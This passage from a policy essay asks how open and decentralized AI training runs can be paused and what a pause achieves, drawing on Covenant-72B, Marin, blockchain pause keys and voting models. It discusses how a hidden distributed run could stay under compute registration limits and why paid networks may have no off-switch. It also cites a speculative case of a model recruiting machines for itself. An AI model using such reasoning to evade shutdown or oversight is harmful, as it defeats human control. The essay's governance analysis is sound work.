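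The validator tested an update by measuring the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying it. To save time, it tested only some of the peers in each round and kept a running ranking. It also compared how much an update helped on the peer's assigned data and on other data. If the update helped more on the other data, the peer had probably copied someone else's work, and the peer received a negative score. The software also scaled the updates so that one unusually large update could not dominate the average.

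The validator was a natural place to stop the run, because the shared model would not have changed if the validator had selected no updates. The storage system was another, because peers exchanged their updates through a single commercial provider, Cloudflare.

Lidin and colleagues also adjusted the run partway through. Fewer peers took part than the schedule required, so the team stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps. Later, when the loss stopped improving, they reduced α from 1 to 0.65. Every peer had to adopt the new value in the same round to keep the copies identical, so the team must have had a way to change settings across the network. Setting α to zero would have frozen the shared model. Peers could have refused the new setting, but they would have needed a different validator to select their updates and a different source of payment.

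Anyone could join the run, but a small team operated it and could presumably have paused it, at least while most peers wanted to be paid.

### The dispute over Bittensor

Covenant AI itself depended on Bittensor, and in April 2026 the two fell out over who controlled the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that he called Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". Three people formally managed upgrades to the network through a multisig, an account that requires several people's approval. Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked.

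Dare accused Steeves of suspending emissions (the new tokens that Bittensor pays out) to Covenant's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its community channels, and declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consultation. He also accused Steeves of timing large token sales to put pressure on the company. Bittensor's main token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

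Steeves replied to each charge the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) recounts. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's three subnets because, he said, they weren't running. He said this had affected their emissions as any other sale on Bittensor would, and that he had no more privileges than an ordinary token holder. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves said Dare had closed his own channels. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, but said he had later restored that ability and had never removed Dare as a moderator. He said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant.

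Steeves did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled the three-person account. His silence doesn't prove Dare right, and Dare had reasons to blame somebody else for a sudden exit that angered many token holders. The Block reports what each man said without settling who was correct. Both agree that Steeves sold tokens tied to Covenant's subnets and intervened in its channels, but they disagree about how much he did, why, and whether he had special powers.

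On either account, a training run that pays its contributors is vulnerable to anyone who can lower the payment. If Dare is right, Steeves alone could cut off the payments that keep peers working, and he did so in a business quarrel. If Steeves is right, he had no such power, but a large investor could still reduce a subnet's emissions by selling. Neither power was designed for safety, and Covenant-72B had already finished training, so nobody used them to stop that run.

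Steeves also predicted that the dispute would produce Bittensor's first "headless" subnets, which run without an owning team. This would make a safety pause harder, because the Covenant team was best placed to notice a problem and halt the run, and a headless subnet would have no such team.

### The "no off-switch" argument

These examples suggest that people can still stop so-called decentralized runs. The worry is that better technology will leave nobody able to do so. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates computers in several places, from decentralized training, in which a community supplies the computers without central coordination. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5 and could have stopped the run as easily as one in a single building. The argument about off-switches concerns decentralized training.

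Kryś and colleagues note that large models need specialized chips, most of which sit in a small number of data centers. This gives governments a place to intervene even after a company publishes a model's weights, because few people can afford to run a large model at scale. If thousands of machines could train or run the model by communicating directly with one another, there would be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". New machines could join without permission, and the network would reorganize itself around any that failed, which would protect a run against a shutdown as well as against crashes.

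They also wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, although several startups wanted to build one. That still seems right. Anyone could take part in Covenant-72B, but it had a validator and a company adjusting the settings. Psyche moved the coordinator onto a blockchain, but Nous screened the participants and chose the models.

Kryś and colleagues took the problem from Alexander Long's 2024 paper, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Long works at Pluralis Research, a startup that wants to train large models in this way. He argues that unpaid volunteers can't supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer network for medical research, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (about 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 2020, while the chips that Meta alone planned to own by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaFLOPS. By contrast, Long estimates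 that Bitcoin mining, whose participants are paid, uses about 70 times as much electricity as Meta's chips would. He therefore proposes giving contributors a share in the model they train, so that they profit when people use it.

The same payments would make the model hard to switch off. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but the model in Long's network would keep running as long as enough machines stayed online. Nearly all of their owners would have to withdraw at about the same time, each giving up income, and outsiders would have to refrain from taking their places. A more capable model would earn more, which would make it harder to persuade people to leave. Long also considers a speculative case in which the model has learned to influence people and recruits new machines for itself, but the argument about money doesn't depend on it.

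He does find one crude way to stop a dangerous run. Outsiders could join it and deliberately submit bad updates until the model stopped learning. This works only if the network can't reliably recognize bad work. If checks took little computation and were nearly perfect, the remaining option might be to physically disrupt communications. Every improvement in protection against saboteurs therefore also protects the run against people trying to stop it for good reasons. Covenant-72B's validator already filters out many bad updates. Nous Research, by contrast, calls practical verification on Psyche an open problem, partly because two machines doing the work correctly can get slightly different results from the same data.

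Long nevertheless believes decentralization would reduce the overall danger from advanced AI. Everyone could inspect the training data and methods, power would be less concentrated, and developers would have less reason to race one another. His design also divides the model among many machines so that nobody can extract a complete copy. Modifying it would then require the community's agreement, so no individual could strip out its safeguards.

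That last feature also matters for a shutdown, because if no complete copy exists outside Long's network, a large enough walkout would disable the model everywhere. The coordinated runs of Psyche and Covenant-72B are fairly easy to halt, but each participant would still have all the weights. Long's claim about lower overall risk is harder to assess, since it rests on a design that nobody had built when he wrote and assumes that communities will govern it well. His own argument about payment is a reason to doubt that assumption, because people who profit from a model are poor judges of whether to turn it off.

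There may still be some time to work on the problem. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way, including Consilience, had used about 1,000 times less compute than centralized training. Covenant-72B reduced the gap, using about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, roughly 140 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a leading model from 2025.

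### What a hidden run would cost

How far the gap could close depends partly on money. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute simulated a developer that wants to train a large model without a government noticing. The simulation assumes a strict international agreement under which owners must register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The developer therefore splits its hardware into nodes below that limit and connects them by ordinary internet lines at 100 megabits per second. The authorities are actively looking for the developer, which has about two years to finish.

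The simulator first estimates how much of the work is wasted. It multiplies the raw number of operations by an efficiency factor, η, which is itself a product of several smaller factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first, η_H, accounts for the time nodes spend training alone, while their copies of the model drift apart. The loss is typically 2% to 10%. The second accounts for compression, and Rahman used the results from Covenant-72B to set it at 0.99, a loss of 1%. The third, η_rep, accounts for averaging updates from many copies that have learned from different data. This loss is usually the largest, and η_rep can fall as low as 0.15. The last applies only if several nodes share one copy of the model and have to send each other intermediate results.

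A further adjustment accounts for the nodes' limited memory. A small node can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer trains it on far more text than is ideal. A central data center could achieve the same quality with fewer operations. The table shows the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each of three sizes of run, which correspond to limits in existing laws or proposals.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Hardware | η | Central run of equal quality (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
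|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 nodes of 16 H100 chips | 0.80 | 1.3×10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 nodes of 16 GH200 chips | 0.37 | 6.4×10²⁴ | $30.7 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 nodes of 16 H100 chips | 0.39 | 2.1×10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The first row slightly exceeds its target because the developer can't buy part of a node. Beyond that row, costs rise much faster than the size of the run. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ multiplies the cost by 19, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by more than 120. According to the quality column, the developer would spend $3.8 billion at 10²⁶ on a model that a central data center could match with about a fifth of the computing.

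The lower figures are more reliable than the highest one. Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes that the developer can find enough good text and that all the nodes finish each round at the same time. Rahman considers it a robust conclusion that such a run could cross the limits, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the exact numbers above 10²⁶.

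We can't infer from these prices what a volunteer community could do, because the simulated developer has plenty of money, buys all the hardware and controls every node. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, its training is distributed but not decentralized. A community would divide the cost among its members, and the 34 nodes needed for 10²⁵ FLOP are only about twice the average number of peers in a round of Covenant-72B. But Rahman's nodes would train for up to two years, using faster, less precise arithmetic, and a community would have to keep its members' machines in the run for that long.

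The authorities would struggle to find the hidden developer, but once they did, one order could shut down every node. A community's run is easy to find because it has to recruit in public, but stopping it means reaching enough of the owners, which is hard. Rahman doubts that limits on internet speed or monitoring of traffic would expose a hidden run, and has more confidence in whistleblowers and a registry of chips. The registry could also help with a community's run by showing who owns the machines. Covenant-72B's peers would probably have been on it, since eight B200s do about as much work as 18 H100s, judging by Rahman's performance figures for Nvidia's chips, and that is just over the proposed limit.

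## What does a pause achieve if anyone can continue the run?

When a project pauses a run, it stops only its own computers. Other people may be able to copy the latest public checkpoint and finish the training. How much the pause achieves depends on how hard that would be, and on whether the finished model could do anything that models already available for download can't.

### What an outsider needs

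To continue the run, an outsider first needs a recent checkpoint. Maurya (2024) lists its contents as the weights, the optimizer's state and small records such as the state of the random number generator. MaxText, a program that trains language models, has one setting that loads only the weights and another that loads the full state (*GCS bucket-based checkpointing*).

The optimizer's state takes up a lot of storage, but it can be replaced. Marin stored its 8B model's weights and optimizer state as 32-bit numbers. With two running averages for every weight, a full checkpoint would take up about 96 gigabytes, of which the weights are only a third. When Marin moved the 32B model's weights into a new architecture, the model returned to its earlier loss after training on less than 0.4% as many tokens as it had before the move.

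An outsider needs the original data in the original order only to reproduce exactly the model the project would have made. Marin's code reveals the order, because the software calculates it instead of storing a list. For most of the 32B run it used the formula

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the length of the dataset, x is a position in it, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. Someone who merely wants a capable model can use other text. Marin switched the 8B model to a largely different dataset after about 4.7 trillion tokens and expected a large spike in the loss. The loss jumped briefly, then settled slightly below its earlier level.

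Hardware is harder to get than files. In the 8B model's format, a model with 535 billion weights and its optimizer state would take up about 6.4 terabytes, the entire memory of 80 H100 chips, before any training begins. Continuing a run also takes skill, but others can learn some of it from open development. For instance, Marin explains in its account of the 32B run that limiting unusually large updates made the loss spikes less severe but didn't eliminate them.

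The table compares what three projects publish and when. The entries for OLMo describe Ai2's usual practice.

| Requirement | Marin | OLMo | Psyche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | During training | Software during training; full recipe with the finished model | During training |
| Data and its order | During training | With the finished model | Clients receive text and work out their shares during training |
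| Weights from partway through | Afterwards, for the 8B model | With the finished model | During training |
| Optimizer state | Saved, but not mentioned on the 32B model's page | With the finished model, for the first OLMo models | New clients can join from the shared checkpoint |

Psyche gives an outsider the most help in continuing a run, because its network has to supply newcomers with current weights. Marin shares less than its reputation for openness might suggest. It promised to work in real time but released a number of checkpoints of the 8B model only once the model was ready to present. If a project publishes everything except its recent weights, an outsider has to restart from the beginning or from an old checkpoint.

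### The price of finishing: an illustration

Suppose that developers pause a run of 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP at 60%. This was the planned size of Marin's 535B run, but the pause is invented. An outsider with the latest checkpoint would have 40% of the work left:

0.4 × 2.7×10²⁴ = 1.08×10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 GPU might perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, the remaining work would take 750,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $1.5 million.

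Two dollars an hour was recently a fair price for an H100, at least for customers who committed to a long rental. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The price is higher now. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. By 28 November, an H100 cost $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These measures use different data, so they indicate a range rather than a trend.

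| Last public checkpoint | GPU-hours left | At $2.00 | At $2.95 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 750,000 | $1.5 million | $2.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 30% | 1,312,500 | $2.6 million | $3.9 million | $4.6 million |
| None | 1,875,000 | $3.8 million | $5.5 million | $6.6 million |

If the last public checkpoint is at 30%, the outsider has to repeat work the project has already done, and the cost rises by three quarters. Newer chips wouldn't help much. A B200 does a little more than twice the work of an H100, but at the EconoTimes price of $9.52 an hour, the 60% case would cost about $3.2 million.

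These sums cover only chip rental for a run that goes well. In Marin's 32B run, the team threw away a whole final stage of 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to about a sixth of the training behind the finished model. An outsider would probably waste some computing too, and would also have to pay staff.

The chips may not be available at any price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. They have apparently become easier to get since. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks, although EconoTimes reported that the H100 price was still rising in late November.

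Someone continuing the run could also use less compute by skipping ahead to the cooldown, the final stage, in which the learning rate falls. Developers don't have to decide in advance when to begin it. Marin first cooled down its 8B model because suitable data was running low. That cooldown ended at 4.78 trillion tokens, 37% of the eventual total, and the model already scored 65.3% on MMLU, compared with 66.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

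Marin's second cooldown took about a tenth of the whole run. A cooldown of that proportion in the imaginary run would cost roughly $550,000 at $2.95 an hour. An outsider could therefore get a usable model from the 60% checkpoint for about a quarter of the price of finishing the run, though the model would be weaker.

The cost of continuing the run would stop most individuals and probably most volunteer groups, unless they could find a donor, but cost alone wouldn't stop a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group.

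### What the pause still does

A pause denies outsiders the project's computing power, which the project may have received for free. To continue the run, they would have to find a donor, as Marin did for its 535B run, or pay. The project's staff, who know things about the run that they never wrote down, would also stop working on the model. A continuation would lack the project's name, so users would have less reason to trust it, and companies that offer open models to their customers might prefer not to be associated with it.

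The pause also gives the project time. With 1,000 H100s, the outsider would need 31 days to finish the last 40% of the imaginary run, or 55 days to finish from the 30% checkpoint. Marin allowed about 25 days to get its own hardware working, so a competent outsider who started at once might finish in two to three months. If the danger were the model's ability to find software flaws, the project could use those weeks to warn the makers of the affected software. It could also repeat the test if the first result were doubtful.

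Finally, a pause signals concern to people who can act on it. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to anyone who continues the run, and funders could decline to support them. They might not have known there was a problem if the project had quietly carried on.

But attackers can read the same announcement. If developers stop a run because the model has become good at cyberattacks, they in effect recommend the checkpoint to anyone planning one. Downloads could rise when the project wants them to fall, and removing the file would not delete the copies people already have. This is less of a concern when a run stops because the loss is spiking, since few people want that checkpoint. A project that delays the release of its checkpoints avoids much of this problem.

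A pause could also leave the model with less careful developers. The people most willing to continue after a safety warning are likely to be those who take it least seriously, and nothing obliges them to keep the training records public. If they stopped publishing the records, the original developers and onlookers would know less about the model than they did before the pause. There is no precedent to test these predictions, but they are still a good reason for a project to check who has the checkpoint before it explains why it stopped.

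### The marginal-risk argument

Some would say that pausing an open run is hardly worthwhile when stronger models are already available. This argument relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, including closed models and older tools such as web search. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this idea to open-weight models in 2024. In their framework, an analyst has to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence that the open model makes it worse. The analyst should also consider how easily people could defend against the added danger, and state the assumptions behind the answer.

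Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning about releasing models also applies to a pause. If stronger weights are already downloadable, stopping a weaker run prevents little. Kryś and colleagues recommend the same test for decentralized training. They think governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the leading ones and good enough defences become available.

Existing open-weight models are cheap enough that an attacker would choose the unfinished model only if they wanted something very specific from it. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by a company that sells data on computing prices, compares eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones. The cheapest suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much per task as a closed model of similar ability. Running an open-weight model on rented chips cost $0.12 to $0.35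 per million tokens of output, provided the chips were always busy. At the higher rate, the $2.2 million needed to finish the imaginary run would buy over six trillion tokens.

Marin's models have offered little that was unavailable elsewhere. In the comparison Marin published with its 32B model, its model averaged 65.2% over 19 tests, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 68.1%, and an Nvidia model with only 12 billion weights averaged 68.6%. The gap was much wider on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Marin's model scored 15.3%, Qwen 36.3% and Nvidia's model 68.3%. Even among fully open models, Ai2's Olmo 3 32B was well ahead in mathematics and coding by December 2025, according to the Google Open Source Blog.

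The same is broadly true of Marin's later models, such as Snowball, which Feuer places about a year behind its best open-weight rivals. The company Arcee already had a downloadable model of similar scale to the 535B model, with 400 billion weights and trained on 17 trillion tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Closed models are even further ahead. A pause at Marin would therefore have had little effect on what a typical attacker could do.

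Marin's 32B model, however, did better than Qwen on 8 of the 19 tests despite its lower average. A model that is mediocre overall could likewise lead in one dangerous skill, especially if its developers had trained it on unusual data. The model therefore has to be compared with the downloadable model that is best at the skill that caused alarm.

The gap between fully open and open-weight models can also close even if the fully open projects make no progress. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies now releasing their weights may stop. Releases may also slow for other reasons. EconoTimes reported in November that US limits on advanced computing could delay new models from Z.AI and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that release open weights. If the leading suppliers released no new models for a year, a project like Marin could come close to the best open-weight models without changing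 its plans, so any judgment that its model adds little danger would need regular review.

The marginal risk argument has a further problem when several developers rely on it at once. Two projects training equally dangerous models could each refuse to stop because the other would finish. Each would be right that stopping alone would achieve little, and both models would be released. Marginal risk is a much more convincing reason to continue when a stronger model's weights are already public than when someone only expects them to be.

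### Recipes

The other reply is that people learn more from a public recipe than from the weights of a single model. The recipe helps them train the next model, perhaps with more computing power or with data that the original developers deliberately left out.

Marin's history supports this. The team copied the dimensions of its 32B model from OLMo 2 and modelled its method of skipping bad updates on OLMo's code. But Marin also borrowed from companies that keep their data private. For the 8B model, it based its method of testing data sources partly on Llama 3's and took a method of averaging weights from DeepSeek. Arcee's report also contains practical warnings, for example that a published method for splitting up numbers could become extremely slow on some documents. People can learn more from fully open projects because these publish working code and their failures, but much of the knowledge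 would circulate without them.

By the time a project pauses, most of its recipe is already public, and stopping the computers can't withdraw it. A pause withholds only what the team would have learned from the rest of the run, though that can be valuable. Marin noticed a fault in its shuffling method near step 190,000 of its 192,000-step 32B run. After the team fixed it and replaced the mathematics data, the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. If the team had paused that run at 60%, an outsider who continued it would have inherited the fault and had to discover it alone.

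## What rule should trigger a pause, and how many people should it take?

Marin's guidelines contain no safety condition for stopping a run, but a project that wanted one could adapt rules from open-source software or blockchain networks. Large open-source software projects have written rules for settling disagreements, though most of these would be too slow for a training run. Some blockchain networks have faster written rules for stopping in an emergency, and these treat stopping and restarting as separate decisions.

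### How open-source projects decide

The simplest arrangement gives the founder the final decision. Guido van Rossum, who started the programming language Python, was its "Benevolent Dictator for Life" until he stepped down in July 2018, according to *PEP 13* (2018), the project's governance document. A founder could stop a training run with one message if somebody could reach them, but they are often the person who most wants the run to finish.

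A steering council of five replaced van Rossum. *An update on Python's governance* describes its power as absolute except over how its own members are elected, though the council is supposed to use that power as little as possible. It decides by a strict majority of the members who don't abstain. Python sets no minimum length for a council vote, so under the same rules three members could in principle stop a training run within the hour. But every member has to vote or explicitly abstain, so one person on a long flight could delay the result. The others can replace a member only after that member has been out of touch for a month.

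The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, uses lazy consensus for small decisions, meaning that silence counts as agreement. A developer announces a change and makes it if nobody objects within, say, three days. A formal vote on a code change needs three votes in favor, and a single vote against is a veto. Nobody can override a veto, but the objector can withdraw it. A veto is valid only if the objector gives a technical reason, such as a security weakness.

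An Apache-style veto takes effect immediately, but like other merge rights, it would matter mainly before launch. To stop a run in progress, the project would probably need a procedural vote, which passes by simple majority and should generally stay open for at least 72 hours. At the rate Marin planned for its 535B run, the model would train on another 675 billion tokens during those 72 hours.

An Apache release goes ahead if at least three members of the project's management committee approve it and more of them vote for it than against. Nobody can veto it. If someone finds a serious problem, the community generally cancels the vote, but in most cases the release manager makes the final decision. This rule is reasonable for ordinary software, because a project can follow a bad release with a corrected one, but it would be a poor rule for publishing a dangerous model's weights, which can't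 be withdrawn once they are out.

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, lets its developers overrule their leader by a general resolution. Under Debian's constitution (2022), they discuss a resolution for two to three weeks and then vote for two more. The project leader can shorten each stage by a week, so the fastest decision takes about two weeks. A decision can also take much longer. Debian's *General Resolution* (2021), which proposed changes to this process, began on 20 November 2021 under the older rules, and voting closed almost ten weeks later, on 28 January 2022. Marin's whole 535B run was supposed to take about 80 days, so a decision that slow would have taken most of the run.

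Debian also has a faster procedure, which lets developers put a decision by the leader or the leader's delegates on hold immediately if enough of them sponsor a resolution against it. The project then votes at once on whether the hold should last until the full vote. The number of sponsors must be at least the square root of the number of developers, but never has to exceed ten. A team of ten would therefore need four sponsors, and a project with 100 or more developers needs ten. The leader can also act alone when a decision is urgent. If it became urgent only because people neglected it, the leader can do this only when there is a fixed deadline.

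Of these rules, Debian's hold is the best model for a safety pause because it lets a small minority stop something quickly and a larger group then decide whether the stop should continue.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people a rule requires affects how often it leads to the wrong decision, even if everyone has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

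In their model, N people each estimate the value of doing something that would in fact be harmful. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks the action would be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). Then p is about 16% for one person, but with four people P is about 50%. If each of them is free to act alone, the group goes ahead about half the time with something most of its members would correctly reject. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it occurs even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The most optimistic person decides, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

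If any member of a project can pause a run, the project will pause too often, because the most alarmed member decides. Letting any member publish a checkpoint similarly leads to too much publishing, since the decision falls to the most careless member. Open development makes this worse because it increases the number of people who could continue a paused run.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse matters more when the action is irreversible. A needless pause wastes some time, but a published checkpoint stays public, so a project should let a few people pause a run and require broad agreement to publish the weights. Apache's rules are almost the opposite, since they let one person block a code change, which would be easy to undo, but not a release.

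People can reduce the curse without a formal vote by taking it into account. Someone who is alone in wanting to publish should treat the others' reluctance as evidence against it. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever they estimate a benefit above zero, but if four people could each act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, so they also suggest a majority vote among those able to act. They leave open whether people who would only be affected should vote too.

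One objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done badly in the past, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone was a useful correction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on their admission to defend acting alone. Neither side has counted the cases, so history doesn't settle the matter. For a training run, though, the objection supports giving a lone dissenter some power to stop it, since Ellsberg was more like an engineer who raises an alarm than a manager who wants to carry on.

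### A panel of seven

Suppose a project appoints seven people to review its test results and decide whether to pause training. Each has a 1% chance of wrongly voting to pause when the model is safe, and a 30% chance of noticing the danger when it is not. These rates are invented, but a low chance of noticing seems realistic for a capability that nobody has seen before.

If the members judge independently and one vote is enough, the chance of a needless pause is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. If the rule requires two votes, we subtract the chance that exactly one person votes to stop, which is 7 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶, or 6.6%, leaving 0.2%. The same method gives the chance of stopping a dangerous run. The last two columns assume that the members all make the same judgment half the time, perhaps because they have read the same analysis, and judge independently the rest of the time.

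| Votes needed | Needless pause, independent | Danger stopped, independent | Needless pause, half shared | Danger stopped, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 92% | 3.9% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 67% | 0.6% | 49% |
| 4 (majority) | About 1 in 3 million | 13% | 0.5% | 21% |

A majority rule almost never stops a safe run, but it misses seven dangers out of eight. Dangers are hard to notice, so even when two or three members spot one, the others outvote them.

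The choice between one vote and two is closer. A one-vote rule catches more dangers but causes more false alarms. Over ten reviews of a safe model, it would have about a 50% chance of causing at least one needless pause, compared with 2% for a two-vote rule. People might also stop taking the warnings seriously. If the model were dangerous at one review in 100, only about one in eight pauses would be justified under the one-vote rule, compared with three in four under the two-vote rule.

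On the same assumption, the one-vote rule is better only if missing a danger is at least 26 times as bad as pausing needlessly. It could easily be that much worse if the danger is catastrophic and the pause lasts a day, but it might not be if the pause lasts several months. Shorter and cheaper pauses should therefore take fewer people to call.

A panel is less useful when its members tend to judge alike. If all seven members always thought alike, every rule would give the same result as a single reviewer, with 1% false alarms and 30% of dangers caught. Under the two-vote rule, half-shared judgment triples the false alarms and lowers the detection rate from 67% to 49%. Majority voting catches more dangers than it does with independent members, but only because all the members sometimes notice a danger together. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce a group's bias only if its members'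 biases are partly independent. A project could encourage independence by choosing members from different fields, giving them different tests to examine and asking for written judgments before they talk.

### Emergency pause keys

Some blockchain networks already let a few people stop something quickly but require more people to restart it. Stopping has to be fast because a thief who finds a flaw in the software can take the money within minutes. In April 2026, an attacker took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency project. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that the holders of an emergency key froze the project's main contracts about 46 minutes later, which blocked two more attempts. The freeze did not recover the money already taken.

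Optimism is a group of networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain on which they keep users' funds. Its emergency pause blocks withdrawals of those funds so that an attacker can't take them. A Security Council of 13 people has the main authority over the pause. Optimism's *Protocol Upgrade #8* raised the number of members who must approve a decision from four to ten. The higher threshold protects users against a small group misusing its power, but it makes the council slow.

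The Optimism Foundation therefore holds a separate role, the pause deputy. According to Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, the deputy can start a pause but can't end one. The council can dismiss the deputy at any time and can end a pause early. Otherwise the pause expires after about three months, or six if someone pauses one network first and then all of them together. After that, nobody can start another until the council resets the mechanism, so the deputy can't keep the networks frozen with repeated pauses. Optimism's *Superchain Configuration* specifies that the council can also restart the countdown on an active pause.

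Optimism's *DeputyPauseModule*, a proposed specification for the deputy's key, requires that the pause can take effect within 30 minutes of being authorized. It also assumes that everyone involved already has a clear list of the cases that justify a pause. Under an earlier arrangement, the engineers on security duty at OP Labs, a company that develops the software, could use a pause that the Foundation had signed in advance. Optimism's *Superchain withdrawal pause test* (2025) reports that its team completed a trial pause on a test network on 14 April 2025 and scheduled one on the main network for a month later. A rehearsal would be just as useful for a training run, because it would show whether the job stays stopped.

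L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that the council of Arbitrum, a similar network, takes at least 24 hours on average to act because its members check proposals carefully. L2BEAT, a group that monitors such networks, would leave the council to those checks and give the power to pause to a separate, faster party, as long as the pause expires and the council can revoke the power. The paper also warns that an attacker could fake an emergency to rush a council into approving something harmful. This is a reason never to treat restarting a training run as urgent.

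Other networks require different numbers of keyholders and allow pauses of different lengths. At ZKsync, three members of the security council can freeze the network for 12 hours, and six can freeze it for seven days. According to OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm that audited the system, members must wait three days before repeating the short freeze and two weeks before repeating the long one. Anyone can unfreeze the network once the freeze period ends.

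Lido, a service that pools people's deposits of Ethereum's currency, lets three members of a committee of six stop withdrawals. The pause lasts 11 days, which Lido set as twice the time its voters need to react, plus one day. This leaves time for a second vote if too few people take part in the first. Each key that triggers a pause works only once, and Lido's rules for these keys limit any pause to 14 days, which is the most damage a dishonest committee could do. Lido's *Security Practices and Processes* explains that pauses in some other parts of its system do not expire, and restarting those parts takes a vote of the token holders.

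Blockchain pauses usually expire because an indefinite freeze would trap people's money. A training run has no depositors, so an AI project has less reason to restart automatically instead of waiting for evidence.

### Coordinated pausing

For such evidence, a project needs tests for dangerous capabilities and a plan for what to do when a model fails one. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a plan for the companies that build the most advanced models. It has five steps:

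1. Developers or outside testers check the model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If it fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and sets up controls on its use. An outside auditor may help.
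5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold stricter than the danger threshold that caused the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could resume training after a small adjustment that brought the score just below the danger threshold. They don't say where to set either threshold, which they consider one of the hardest parts of the scheme.

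The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who can end it. In the first, which is voluntary, each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public. In the second, developers sign a contract that requires them to pause, with fines for breaking it, and they decide together when to resume. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who runs the tests, tells the other developers about a failure and gives permission to restart. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator decides when it ends.

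Alaga and Schuett see the voluntary version as temporary. They find the shared auditor especially promising for the near term but eventually want legal requirements. They acknowledge that there was no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. Agreements between competitors to stop work might also break antitrust law, although an independent auditor could reduce that risk by passing on the warnings.

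Parts of the plan don't fit open development. Alaga and Schuett want developers of the most advanced models not to release the weights. The second step also requires developers to withhold research, much of which an open project has already published. The third step is easier for an open project, because a public announcement reaches every other developer, including people who have copied the project's files.

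### A specimen rule

The following rule adapts their plan to one open project with a panel of seven. The quick stop comes from the blockchain networks, and the limit on members with the same employer comes from Python. The numbers are starting points that a project would have to adjust.

1. Before launch, the project publishes a list of dangerous capabilities, a test for each one, and the score at which the run stops. Testers run every test at least ten times during the run, including before any major change to the data or context length. A missed test counts as a failed one.
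2. The run pauses if the model reaches a stopping score. It also pauses if two panel members sign a written reason that names a capability on the list.
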